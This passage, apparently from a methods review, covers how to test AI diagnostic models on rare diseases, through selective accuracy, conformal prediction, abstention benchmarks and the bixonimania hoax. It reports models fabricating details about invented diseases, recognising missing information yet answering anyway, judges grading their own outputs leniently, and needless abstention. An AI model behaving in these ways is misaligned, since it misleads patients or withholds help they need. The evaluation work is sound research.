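Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the eight small models on ultra-rare diseases, had an accuracy (p) of 4.6%, or 46 correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients. If the rule lets the model answer for 100 of those patients (10%), even a perfect confidence score can select only 46 correct diagnoses, and the other 54 answers will be wrong. Selective accuracy at that 10% therefore can't exceed 46%, however well calibrated the score is.

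To reach a target accuracy τ at coverage c, a model therefore needs p ≥ τ × c. Jiang and colleagues mostly use a target of 50% accuracy at 10% coverage, which requires p to be at least 5%. None of the eight small models meets this minimum, but two of the five medical models do, with p at 6.7% and 7.6%. The 80% target from the cost example raises the minimum to 8% at the same coverage, which rules out all the medical models. The three DeepSeek configurations meet both minimums, with p between 15.8% and 22.4%.

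Passing the test doesn't mean a model will reach the target. At 3% coverage, a rule for Llama-3.1-8B would answer 30 of the 1,000 patients, and with 46 right diagnoses to choose from, the ceiling is 100%. But at 2–3% coverage, selecting answers by the model's own confidence gave a selective accuracy of only about 11%, or roughly 3 right answers out of 30. Under the stricter control for overlap with the reference data, the phenotype retriever's accuracy was 5.2%, just enough to pass the 50% test, but only 12.3% of its most confident tenth of answers were right.

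One objection to the test is that clinicians read the whole list of diseases a model suggests, which for these models can have up to five entries. If an answer counts as right when the correct disease is anywhere on the list, recall@5 replaces p in the formula. The table shows the resulting ceilings at 10% coverage.

| Model | Ceiling, first diagnosis only | Ceiling, list of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
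| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 42% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43% | 73% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 16% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 38% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 7% | 27% |
| BioMistral-7B | 24% | 26% |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 14% | 22% |

On this definition, the 50% target rules out only four of the eight models. One of those four, BioMistral-7B, usually named a single disease despite the instructions, so its figure is weak evidence about lists of five. The objection holds if the tool is meant to suggest diseases to investigate. It doesn't justify a rule that endorses one diagnosis, and Jiang and colleagues have not shown that any confidence score for the four remaining models reaches 50% in practice. The value of k may also need to change, because a list with one right disease still includes four wrong ones that could lead to unnecessary tests.

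### The top score and the gap between the top two

Programs such as the phenotype retriever and Exomiser score every disease or gene on a fixed list. Jiang and colleagues found that endorsing the first candidate when the gap between the first and second scores is large can work much better than endorsing it when its own score is high.

Suppose the top two diseases score 60 and 58 for one patient, and 30 and 18 for another. The first patient's scores may be higher because the record lists more findings, which gives every disease more chances to match. A rule based on the top score would rate the first patient's diagnosis as more reliable, even though the runner-up fits almost as well, while a rule based on the gap between the two scores would favor the second patient's.

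In symbols, each score is the sum of a level b that all candidates share for that patient and a part r that is specific to the candidate. The shared level cancels when one score is subtracted from another:

s₁ − s₂ = (b + r₁) − (b + r₂) = r₁ − r₂

Exomiser, run without genetic data, ranked the right gene first for 13.3% of the patients with ultra-rare diseases. Among the 10% with the largest gaps, it was right for 29.0%, with a confidence interval of roughly 18% to 43%. Selecting 10% by top score instead required breaking a tie among 228 patients at the cut-off, and the selected group's accuracy was between 0% and 4.3%, depending on how the tie was broken.

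The difference was larger for the phenotype retriever. At 10% coverage, its selective accuracy was 45.8% with the top score and 81.0% with the gap. When Jiang and colleagues subtracted an estimate of the shared level from the top score, selective accuracy rose to 80.3%. This is good evidence that the shared level caused the problem, although they chose one setting of the estimate after seeing the results.

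Under the cost rule with k = 4, even a selective accuracy of 81.0% gives a score only slightly above zero. Out of 1,000 patients, the retriever would give 81 right and 19 wrong answers, for a score of 81 − 76 = 5. With 30% of the findings missing, its selective accuracy fell to 62.4%, which would put the score well below zero. Exomiser's 29.0% is far too low to justify endorsing a diagnosis, but it could help a specialist decide which cases to look at first.

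The gap isn't always better than the top score. LIRICAL, another program that ranks diseases, reports the same ranking both as likelihood ratios and as probabilities. When Jiang and colleagues used the likelihood ratios, the gap's AUROC was 0.056 higher than the top score's, but it was 0.281 lower when they used the probabilities. About 80% of the top probabilities were so close to 1 that the differences between candidates largely disappeared.

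Jiang and colleagues prove that scores alone can't establish whether it is better to use the top score or the gap between the top two scores. The same scores could come from a clinic where large gaps indicate correct answers or from one where high top scores do, so comparing the rules requires patients with known diagnoses. The gap is also useful only when the two highest-scoring answers differ. When Jiang and colleagues sampled ten answers per case from a language model, those two answers were identical in 87.7% of cases.

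### When the right disease is missing from the list

The gap between the top two scores is a poor way to tell whether any candidate is right. If one patient's top scores are 60 and 50 and another's are 15 and 5, the gap is 10 for both, even though the second patient's low scores suggest that nothing on the list fits. This matters for rare diseases because Orphanet adds more than a hundred a year, and a program can't suggest a disease that is not yet on its list.

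Jiang and colleagues couldn't test this with their patient records, because the right disease is nearly always on the retriever's list. Instead, they used SciFact, a dataset for testing how well a program finds scientific abstracts relevant to a claim, and hid some abstracts so that some claims had no relevant ones left. The table gives the AUROC for each question when they hid 10%, 25% or 50% of the abstracts.

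| Share hidden | Is any relevant abstract left? Top score | Is any relevant abstract left? Gap | Is the first abstract relevant? Top score | Is the first abstract relevant? Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.696 | 0.647 | 0.759 | 0.835 |
| 25% | 0.717 | 0.680 | 0.753 | 0.833 |
| 50% | 0.724 | 0.696 | 0.794 | 0.836 |

The top score was better at detecting a missing answer, while the gap was better at judging the first result. This division was less clear for matching disease names in text to a catalogue. With one scoring method, the top score did better than the gap at both tasks. With another, the top score depended so much on the wording of the name that the gap sometimes did better at both. Correcting the top score for the wording gave the best results there.

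A diagnostic tool may therefore need two rules, one that checks whether any disease fits well enough and one that checks whether the best-fitting disease fits clearly better than the others. Nobody has yet tested such a pair of rules on patients whose disease is missing from the list.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Testoni and Calixto used conformal prediction to turn repeated samples into a set of possible answers. The method sets a cut-off with a mathematical guarantee, which for diagnosis is that the set includes the right disease for at least a chosen share of patients, such as 90%.

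The method requires solved cases that were not used to train the model. Suppose there are 99. For each one, the tester records how badly the model scored the right diagnosis, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave it. The tester then sorts the 99 values from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the cut-off. For a new patient, the set includes every disease whose value is no higher than the cut-off.

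If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 solved cases, the value for the true diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among them. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90, in which case the set includes the diagnosis. With n solved cases and an allowed failure rate α, the cut-off is the value in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. The guarantee holds even for a badly calibrated model, though a poor model will produce large, unhelpful sets.

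In this field, "coverage" can mean the share of cases that a rule answers or the share of sets that include the right answer. Below, "inclusion rate" refers to the second of these.

The guarantee is an average over all patients. If 90% of patients have common diseases and the sets include the right answer for 98% of them, the method can meet its 90% target even if it succeeds for only 18% of the rest:

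0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.18 = 0.90

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that conformal prediction's guarantee did not hold for individual classes of image, and that it failed overall when the mix of classes changed. It suggests reweighting the solved cases to match the mix at the clinic. This is rarely possible for ultra-rare diseases, because a clinic may have no past patients with most of them.

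Diseases absent from the data cause a more basic problem. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, studied programs that can name only the labels in their existing data. If the next patient has a new disease, such a program's set can't include it, so the inclusion rate can't exceed 1 minus the chance of a new disease, whatever target the tester chose. In one of their examples, with 100 past cases and a 50% chance that the next one has a new label, sets meant to include the true label 90% of the time can do so at most 50% of the time.

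Testers can estimate this chance the same way as the singleton rate. If 60 of 300 past patients have a disease that no other patient in the data has, the chance is roughly 20%.

Xie and colleagues restore the guarantee by adding a "joker" to the set when a new disease is plausible. The joker stands for every disease not in the data. Adding it is honest, but it doesn't show which other diseases the doctor should consider, so in practice a set that contains the joker is a reason to defer.

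The phenotype retriever can name any of 8,553 diseases, including diseases absent from the solved cases. But its scores may follow a different pattern for those absent diseases, so a cut-off chosen using other diseases may still be wrong for them.

Jiang and colleagues tested this with a related method, which sets a cut-off for endorsing the first diagnosis and is meant to guarantee a maximum error rate among the endorsed ones. They repeatedly divided their cases into one part for setting the cut-off and another for testing it. When the test part contained only diseases absent from the first part, the error rate exceeded the maximum in 11–44% of the divisions. When they divided patients at random, it exceeded the maximum in 13–23%. The ranges overlap, so unseen diseases don't always make the guarantee fail more often, but in the worst case it failed about twice as often with them.

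### When new cases differ from the old ones

A cut-off can fail when the population changes, even if no disease is new. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes an extreme case with programs that predict chronic kidney disease. On hospital records from a different population, sets of answers meant to include the right one 90% of the time did so only 22–25% of the time. Two of the programs mostly gave sets with a single answer, which would have looked like certainty to a doctor. A hospital that checks how often the sets include the right answer on its own solved cases would at least notice the failure.

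A simple threshold can also fail when it is applied to a different set of questions from the one used for calibration. When Moon calibrated probabilities on one collection of trivia questions and applied a 75% threshold to another, the rule answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than always abstaining. When the collections were swapped, the rule was too cautious but did not score worse than always abstaining.

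Terven and colleagues trained a separate program to select answers from the language model Qwen3-14B. On questions from the collection used for training, the program had a coverage (the share of questions answered) of 30.9%, compared with 20.2% for a simpler confidence filter. Its selective risk (the share of those answers that were wrong) was 14.5%, compared with 23.0% for the filter. On a different collection, it still scored better than the filter but worse than always abstaining. A rule that works well on one set of published cases may therefore be harmful at a particular hospital.

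*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which is to give more weight to solved questions that resemble the new ones. This brought the inclusion rate closer to the target on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. But reweighting requires some similar solved questions, and for an ultra-rare disease there may be none.

### How many cases a guarantee needs

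Jiang and colleagues also estimated the number of solved cases needed to certify the retriever's accuracy at 10% coverage, allowing a 10% chance that the certificate is wrong.

| Accuracy to certify | Answered cases needed | Patients needed at 10% coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | About 2,660 | About 26,600 |
| 70% | About 50 | About 500 |
| 60% | About 20 | About 200 |

The number for 80% is so large because the retriever's measured accuracy at this coverage was 81.0%, and it takes a great many cases to distinguish 81% from slightly less than 80%. A rough calculation gives a similar number:

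n ≈ 1.28² × 0.81 × 0.19 / (0.81 − 0.80)² ≈ 2,500

Here 1.28 is the standard multiplier for a one-sided 90% confidence limit. Certifying at least 80% accuracy would take far fewer cases if the system were right 90% of the time.

Phenopacket Store has 4,780 patients with ultra-rare diseases, less than a fifth of the 26,600 required. That requirement is calculated as if the cases were independent. Patients with the same disease are not, so the true number is probably even higher. For now, this system and this collection cannot support an 80% guarantee for ultra-rare diseases. A 70% guarantee looks possible in theory, but it would still apply only to patients like those in the collection, and it is below the threshold for k = 4.

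### Patients who are never flagged as reliable

A rule based on the gap can exclude whole groups of patients. Jiang and colleagues looked at the 10% of patients in their full sample with the largest gaps, whose diagnoses the rule would flag as reliable. The rule flagged 24.6% of patients with more than fifteen recorded findings, but none of the 217 patients with only one or two.

The gap tends to grow with the number of recorded findings, so for patients with one or two findings it could not reach the cut-off even when the retriever's diagnosis was right. The retriever was right for 19.4% of these 217 patients, or about 42, and none of them was flagged. Lower accuracy doesn't explain the missing flags, since 19.4% is not much below the 24.0% for patients with eight to eleven findings.

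Patients often have few recorded findings if they are at their first visit, see a generalist, or live where doctors don't routinely record detailed findings. They may also have the least access to a specialist who could make the diagnosis without the tool. When the tool defers, the patient's doctor still receives the list of possible diseases, but may read the missing flag as a sign that the diagnosis is wrong.

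Removing the link between the score and the number of findings lowered selective accuracy on ultra-rare diseases. At 10% coverage, the best correction Jiang and colleagues found gave 70.7%, compared with 81.0% for the gap. Another option is to set a separate cut-off for patients with few findings, but there may be no cut-off at which the answers for these patients are reliable enough to endorse.

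Accuracy also varies among flagged patients. It was 81.0% for ultra-rare diseases when the rule selected only among patients known to have one, which a clinic can't do before the diagnosis. When Jiang and colleagues applied one cut-off to the whole sample, accuracy among flagged patients was 71.0% (confidence interval 59% to 80%). About a third of those patients had a disease of undocumented prevalence, and the retriever was less accurate for them. The 71.0% figure is more realistic for a clinic, and it is below the 80% needed to justify endorsing the answers at k = 4.

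## How to test whether the model recognises what cannot be answered

The tests so far mostly use questions that have a right answer. People also ask about diseases that don't exist, start from a mistaken belief, leave out a fact the answer depends on, or want to know something nobody has found out. For these questions, called known unknowns, the right response is to say that the answer is unknown, doesn't exist or can't be given from the information supplied.

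### Four kinds of known unknown

| Kind | Example | What a good reply does | Answerable control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The condition does not exist | "How do doctors treat hemophilia lymphoma?" | Explains that there is no known disease of that name | The same question about a real ultra-rare disease |
| False premise | "My husband has neurofibromatosis type 1. Only mothers pass it on, so can our children skip the check-up?" | Corrects the belief, because either parent can pass it on | The same question without the false belief |
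| Missing fact | "My daughter has hemolytic anemia, a low platelet count and kidney damage. Which disease is it?" | Lists the possible diseases and the tests that distinguish them | The same case with the test results |
| Nobody knows yet | "How long do people live with this disease?", about a disease known from two young children | Explains that doctors have followed too few patients to say | The same question about a disease with long-term records |

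A bare "I don't know" is a safe reply to the question about the invented disease, but it would leave the parent in the second example with a mistaken belief that could harm the children. Testers therefore need to decide in advance what a good reply to each question contains.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a missing fact from an unknown answer by whether more detail about the case would make the question answerable. Test results could settle the girl's diagnosis, but no detail about one child shows how long other patients will live. The classification also covers questions that depend on personal values, are unclearly worded, or concern events after the model's training. This last group matters for rare diseases because a model may deny that a disease exists if doctors first described it after the model's training ended.

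"Nobody knows yet" does not include questions on which there are some studies but weak ones, such as whether trametinib helps in Noonan syndrome.

### Writing the questions and their controls

To invent diseases, Jung and Gonen replaced half the words in real terms with words from other terms, or with blends of two words. They produced 109,573 candidates, including names of events and places, and discarded the 28% that appeared in their reference collection of documents. A later web search on a subset still flagged 4.6% as real. For rare diseases, testers should also search Orphanet, OMIM and PubMed.

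A doctor should then check whether each name could describe a real condition. "Hemophilia lymphoma", one of Jung and Gonen's terms, could mean lymphoma in somebody who has hemophilia, and a model that explained how to treat such a patient would not be making anything up. A syndrome named after two invented doctors avoids this problem.

*Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models correct false premises, using a method that could also work for rare diseases. The researchers collected 994 myths about cancer treatment and had a language model turn them into questions from patients. Another model answered the questions, a third judged whether each answer corrected the myth, and the researchers kept the questions whose answers did not. Cancer specialists then reviewed 888 questions and accepted 585. They rejected some because the correction no longer applied, for example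 when the correction was that surgery had alternatives but the patient was already having the operation.

The best of the models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, fully corrected 27% of the false premises, and GPT-4o 6%. Zhu and colleagues selected questions that models had already failed, so these rates don't show how often the models would miss a false premise in an ordinary question. About half of the candidate questions came from GPT-4o's failures, which also biases the comparison against GPT-4o.

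The usual way to create a question with a missing fact is to delete something from an answerable one. Kirichenko and colleagues removed everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. This is too crude for diagnosis, where a more realistic case has most of the findings but lacks the decisive one. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to find and remove the key details from medical exam questions. A specialist may still work out the answer from what remains, so an expert should confirm that at least two diagnoses are plausible.

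To check that nobody can yet answer a question, the tester needs to search the literature and should record the date of the search. If someone later publishes survival figures for the disease, a question about survival becomes answerable and the tester has to remove it.

Every unanswerable question also needs a closely matched answerable question as a control. If the controls for invented diseases are all well-known diseases, a model can get a perfect score by answering that any disease it doesn't recognise doesn't exist. Patients with real ultra-rare diseases that the model doesn't recognise would get the same answer.

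### Scoring abstention and needless abstention

Suppose a model receives 100 unanswerable questions and 100 answerable controls.

| | Model abstains | Model answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 unanswerable questions | 70 | 30 |
| 100 answerable controls | 20 | 80 |

The 30 answers to unanswerable questions are errors, and so are the 20 abstentions on answerable ones. Three rates describe the result:

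abstention recall = 70 / 100 = 70%

needless abstention = 20 / 100 = 20%

abstention precision = 70 / (70 + 20) ≈ 78%

Recall alone is easy to game, since a model that always abstains gets 100%. Subtracting the needless abstention rate from recall gives 50 percentage points in this example. A model that abstains at random would score about zero on this measure, no matter how often it abstains.

Precision depends on how common unanswerable questions are. If only 50 of 1,000 questions from real users were unanswerable, the same model would abstain correctly on 35 and needlessly on 190, so only 16% of its abstentions would be right. The 80 answers to the controls also need checking, because the table doesn't show whether they are correct.

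Free-text replies are harder to classify as answers or abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty, adds caveats or answers only part of the question, so a made-up treatment followed by "but I'm not certain" could count. Zhu and colleagues use three grades. A reply gets 1 if it clearly corrects the false premise, 0 if it shows some awareness of the problem, and −1 if it ignores the problem. Three grades work better for medical questions, where a vague hint may not change what a patient does.

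A reply that correctly abstains can still contain errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found false or invented claims about related matters in 11 of them. Testers should therefore check the rest of the reply, ideally claim by claim.

### Using a model as the judge

With thousands of replies, researchers usually have a language model decide which ones are abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues' judge, Llama 3.1-8B, was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled. That may be good enough to compare models that differ widely, but not to measure a rare error. Suppose a model abstains needlessly on 2% of the controls, and the judge misreads 12% of abstentions and 12% of answers. The measured rate would be

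0.02 × 0.88 + 0.98 × 0.12 ≈ 13.5%

so nearly all the apparent needless abstentions would be the judge's mistakes.

A model that grades answers should also be able to abstain when it can't judge one. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, compared ten physicians with nine models that graded answers to 3,800 questions. Graders could mark an answer correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise to decide. The physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the models abstained on about 0.5% of answers or fewer, and two of these, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained. The two smallest models abstained on 4% and 6% of answers, but one of them abstained most often on the easiest questions.

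This suggests that testers can't rely on a model judge to pick out the replies that need an expert, but it doesn't prove that the models should have abstained more. A neurologist may lack the expertise to grade an answer about childhood infections, while a model has been trained on text about both fields, and all the graders saw a reference answer. The study also concerns grading, so it doesn't show how often the models would abstain if patients asked them questions.

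Philipp and colleagues also found that four of five models graded their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more leniently than models from other families did. The judge should therefore come from a different family from the models being tested. Jung and Gonen used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge all replies, including those from Gemini models, but it agreed well with human annotators on a sample of 120.

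### What models do with invented terms

In PhantomBench, 36,901 of the invented concepts are terms, mostly medical, and the rest are names of things such as festivals and elections. Jung and Gonen asked models whether each concept existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated. The table shows how often some models failed to abstain on a subset of about 1,000 terms from medicine, science and law.

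| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3-14B | 3% | 8% | 2% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 11% | 51% | 6% | 22% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% | 22% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | 37% | 7% | 19% |
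| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |

Whether a model recognises an invented term depends heavily on how the question is worded. Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely said that invented terms existed when asked directly, but when asked what they meant, it explained 42% of them. Patients are unlikely to ask whether their disease exists, so a test that asks only this would make the model look much safer than it is.

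The low rates for "when" partly reflect how Jung and Gonen define abstention. Their definition includes replies that decline to give a date but still treat the term as real. If a model answers that nobody recorded when hemophilia lymphoma first appeared, it counts as abstaining even though it has misled the user.

Newer and larger models were not reliably better. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash on three of the four questions, and Llama 3.3-70B did worse than the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B on three. The two Gemini Flash models are the newest that Jung and Gonen tested, but neither is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the table doesn't show how the strongest would do.

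Medical training also had mixed effects. On invented medical terms, MedGemma-4B failed to abstain 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general model Gemma 3-4B. But BioMistral-7B failed more often than the general Mistral model it builds on (76% vs. 67%).

Some of the best results come from models that abstain a lot in general. Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen 2.5-7B and Qwen 3-8B had the lowest failure rates of the six models that received the full set, but they also tended to abstain more on common, real concepts.

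### Invented diseases as a stand-in for rare ones

Jung and Gonen repeated the questions with real concepts to find out whether models treat rare concepts like invented ones. They counted a concept as rare if its name appeared at most 15 times in the collection's 3.4 billion documents, and as common if it appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question and dataset, the abstention rate on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with the rate on rare concepts and 0.31 with the rate on common ones.

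The models also abstained in similar ways on rare and invented concepts. Jung and Gonen sorted the abstentions into five types, such as admitting uncertainty or suggesting that the user had misspelled something. For a typical model, 9% of the replies on rare concepts would have had to change type to match the mix for invented ones, compared with about 43% for common concepts.

This correlation is good evidence that invented terms can serve as an easy first test of how a model handles unfamiliar names. Any specific information about an invented disease must be wrong, so no expert has to check it. But the correlation doesn't mean that the rates are equal, and many rare diseases probably appear more than 15 times in such a large collection, because databases repeat their names.

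Tests on invented diseases can't replace tests on real ultra-rare ones. A model that responds to both in the same way may be reacting to an unfamiliar name without being able to tell whether the disease exists. Abstaining is right for an invented disease but can withhold information that a patient with a real one needs.

### Bixonimania, a false disease with sources

Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with web search often abstain when asked about invented concepts, probably because the search finds nothing. That protection fails if someone has published false information about an invented disease.

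In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania. Its symptoms included sore eyes and discoloured eyelids, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on reporting in *Nature*, the team published two blog posts and two fake papers on a preprint server, which hosts research that has not been peer reviewed. The papers contained many clues that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper stated that it was entirely made up.

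By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted it. Some users had asked about bixonimania by name, while others had mentioned discoloured eyelids and blue light.

Osmanovic Thunström's own account, in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, is a little less alarming. When the researcher described only symptoms, the chatbots ruled out conjunctivitis, allergies and other explanations before suggesting bixonimania. People were fooled too in at least one case, when a peer-reviewed journal published an article that cited a fake paper and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Neither account gives the number of questions asked or the share of replies that mentioned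 the disease, so the episode shows that chatbots can present a made-up disease as real, but not how often they do.

A model can give a false answer by relying on a bad source or by inventing the details. Gemini's claim about blue light matches the team's story, so it probably came from the planted material. No such material exists for "hemophilia lymphoma", so a model that describes its symptoms has made them up. Asking again may expose invented details, because they can change and lower agreement among samples, but a model that relies on a false paper can repeat the same details every time. A method such as MedConf, which compares a diagnosis with retrieved descriptions of the disease, could even assign higher confidence because of the fake paper.

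A model has to check who wrote the sources, whether they are independent and what they contain. Counting them isn't enough, because a real ultra-rare disease may have as few as bixonimania did.

Testers can tell whether a model makes up facts about an invented disease or believes a false source by asking each question twice, first with web search switched off and then with search results they control. The controlled results would include a fake paper about the disease. For comparison, testers would also ask about real ultra-rare diseases with equally few, but genuine, case reports. A model that abstains without search but accepts the invented disease after seeing the fake paper has believed the source. Testers should keep the fake papers inside the test, because publishing them could mislead patients and researchers.

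Bixonimania itself is no longer a good test question. The hoax is now well known and has a Wikipedia page, so a model may recognise the disease as fake only because its training data described the experiment.

### Cases with a missing fact

AbstentionBench covers a wider range of unanswerable questions, with more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues used it to test 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Abstention recall was nearly perfect on one small set of questions with obviously unknown answers but close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. A high score on obviously unanswerable questions is therefore no evidence that a model will abstain when a patient's history is incomplete.

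Larger models did not abstain better, and the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters performed almost the same. Training models to reason step by step made abstention worse, lowering it by 24% on average in two comparisons. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so their exact scores are out of date.

It is less clear whether more reasoning when answering also does harm. Kirichenko and colleagues found that it generally reduced abstention, but in PhantomBench, GPT-OSS-20B made up meanings less often at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one (41% against 55%). However, at the medium setting the model often ran out of space before answering, and Jung and Gonen excluded those cases.

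Machcha and colleagues tested medical questions directly. Their benchmark, MedAbstain, has four versions of each multiple-choice question:

| | No option to abstain | Option to abstain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete question | Original | Abstaining is needless |
| Key details removed | Model has to guess | Abstaining is appropriate |

One study measured models' uncertainty by the number of answer options in a conformal prediction set, which was designed to include the correct answer 90% of the time. Adding an option to abstain increased uncertainty far more than removing key details from the question did. Larger models, worked examples and instructions to reason step by step brought little improvement.

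The result suggests that developers should offer models an explicit way to abstain, but it is weaker evidence of good judgement than it first appears. Adding an option can enlarge the answer sets even when the model has no idea of the answer. Such a model would need to include about 3.6 of four options on average to capture the right one 90% of the time, and about 4.5 of five. Any abstention also counts as an increase, because the model couldn't abstain before the option was added.

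A fairer test compares complete and incomplete questions when both offer the option to abstain. If a model abstains on 40% of the incomplete questions and 35% of the complete ones, the missing information has made little difference. Machcha and colleagues found that abstention increased most on incomplete questions with the option, so the missing information had some effect on the models' answers.

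MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 medical questions, also tests whether models recognise their limits. *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) uses it to show that models had trouble adjusting their confidence and recognising questions with too little information. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) argues that the two abilities are separate, and reanalyses the set with GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.5.

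Noticing that the right answer is missing from the options is different from recognising that the answer is unknown. Suppose a question describes a patient with clear signs of progeria but lists only four other diseases as options. The case has an answer, so the model should say that none of the options fits. If the description is too vague to support any diagnosis, the model should say so. A single abstention score would not distinguish between these two replies.

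### Telling the model that it may abstain

Sometimes a model notices that a question can't be answered and answers it anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models recognise internally whether a problem is solvable but often don't abstain when it isn't. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, found that when Qwen3-4B explicitly noted in its reasoning that a fact was missing, it still made up an answer more than 40% of the time. If the reasoning text is available, testers should record separately whether the model noticed the gap and whether it told the user.

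A short instruction can help a model abstain when it should. Li and Gu added two sentences telling the model to answer if the information was sufficient and otherwise to abstain. On 744 questions in mathematics, history and science, this raised Qwen3-8B's abstention recall from 47.8% to 78.7%. The model never abstained needlessly, with or without the instruction, but its accuracy on the answerable questions fell slightly, from 92.1% to 90.0%.

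Instructing a model to abstain when information is missing may help less in medicine than in mathematics. A mathematics problem either gives the necessary numbers or doesn't, but a patient's history always leaves something out, and the model has to judge whether the omission matters. The instruction could therefore lead to many needless abstentions.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 general-knowledge questions with four options each, and it got 63.7% right. They then added an option to abstain, warned that some questions might have no correct answer and advised the model to play safe. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, though all of them had a correct answer. It got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong.

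The model therefore gave 337 fewer right answers and 229 fewer wrong ones. If a wrong answer costs k points and a right one earns 1, abstaining was worthwhile only if

229k > 337, or k > 1.47

With k = 4, as in the diagnosis example, the warning improved the total score but left it negative. GPT-4o was not very selective about which questions it declined. Assuming it would otherwise have given the same answers as before, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined, compared with 69% of those it answered.

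Confidence still helped determine which questions the model declined. Kumaran and colleagues measured the model's confidence in the first round, before it could abstain. When its confidence was 10 percentage points higher, it was about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3-27B, while it was answering. Pushing the activity towards the pattern for high confidence reduced abstention to 7.0%, and pushing it in the opposite direction raised abstention to 66.5%. The experiment shows that an internal signal controls abstention, but it is less clear that this signal is confidence in the answer. They found the pattern by comparing questions according to the gap between the model's confidence in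 its best answer and its confidence in the option to abstain, so the pattern may partly represent a tendency to abstain.

Kumaran and colleagues also told the models to abstain below a stated confidence threshold. Moon had found that small open models hardly respond to such instructions. The larger models did respond, but their response depended heavily on the wording. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma 3-27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They then tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. A medical test should also compare the paraphrases on needless abstention, and its final score should come from questions not used to choose the prompt.

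## How to test whether the answer conveys the strength of the evidence

The evidence on many questions about rare diseases is weak. A model can correctly report that three patients improved on a drug and still mislead by adding that the drug is effective. To test for this, researchers can take claims that experts have graded by certainty and compare those grades with how certain the model's answers sound.

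### The scales experts use

Reviewers of medical treatments often use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate, for each outcome, how confident they are that the estimated effect is the true one. The table paraphrases the definitions of the four levels in *Patient Education and Self‐Management in Adults With Temporomandibular Disorders* and adds the wording that GRADE guidance suggests for each.

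| Level | Meaning | Suggested wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | The true effect is close to the estimate | "The drug reduces pain" |
| Moderate | It is probably close, but could differ substantially | "The drug probably reduces pain" |
| Low | It may differ substantially | "The drug may reduce pain" |
| Very low | It probably differs substantially | "The evidence is very uncertain" |

By convention, reviewers start by rating evidence from randomized trials as high and evidence from all other studies as low, as *Non-randomised evaluations of strategies to increase participant retention in randomised controlled trials* explains. They lower the rating if the studies have design flaws, are too small for a precise estimate, have conflicting results, address a somewhat different question, or probably leave out unpublished failures. They can raise it if the effect is very large, if it grows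 with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden it. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* stresses that rating the evidence and recommending a treatment are separate steps.

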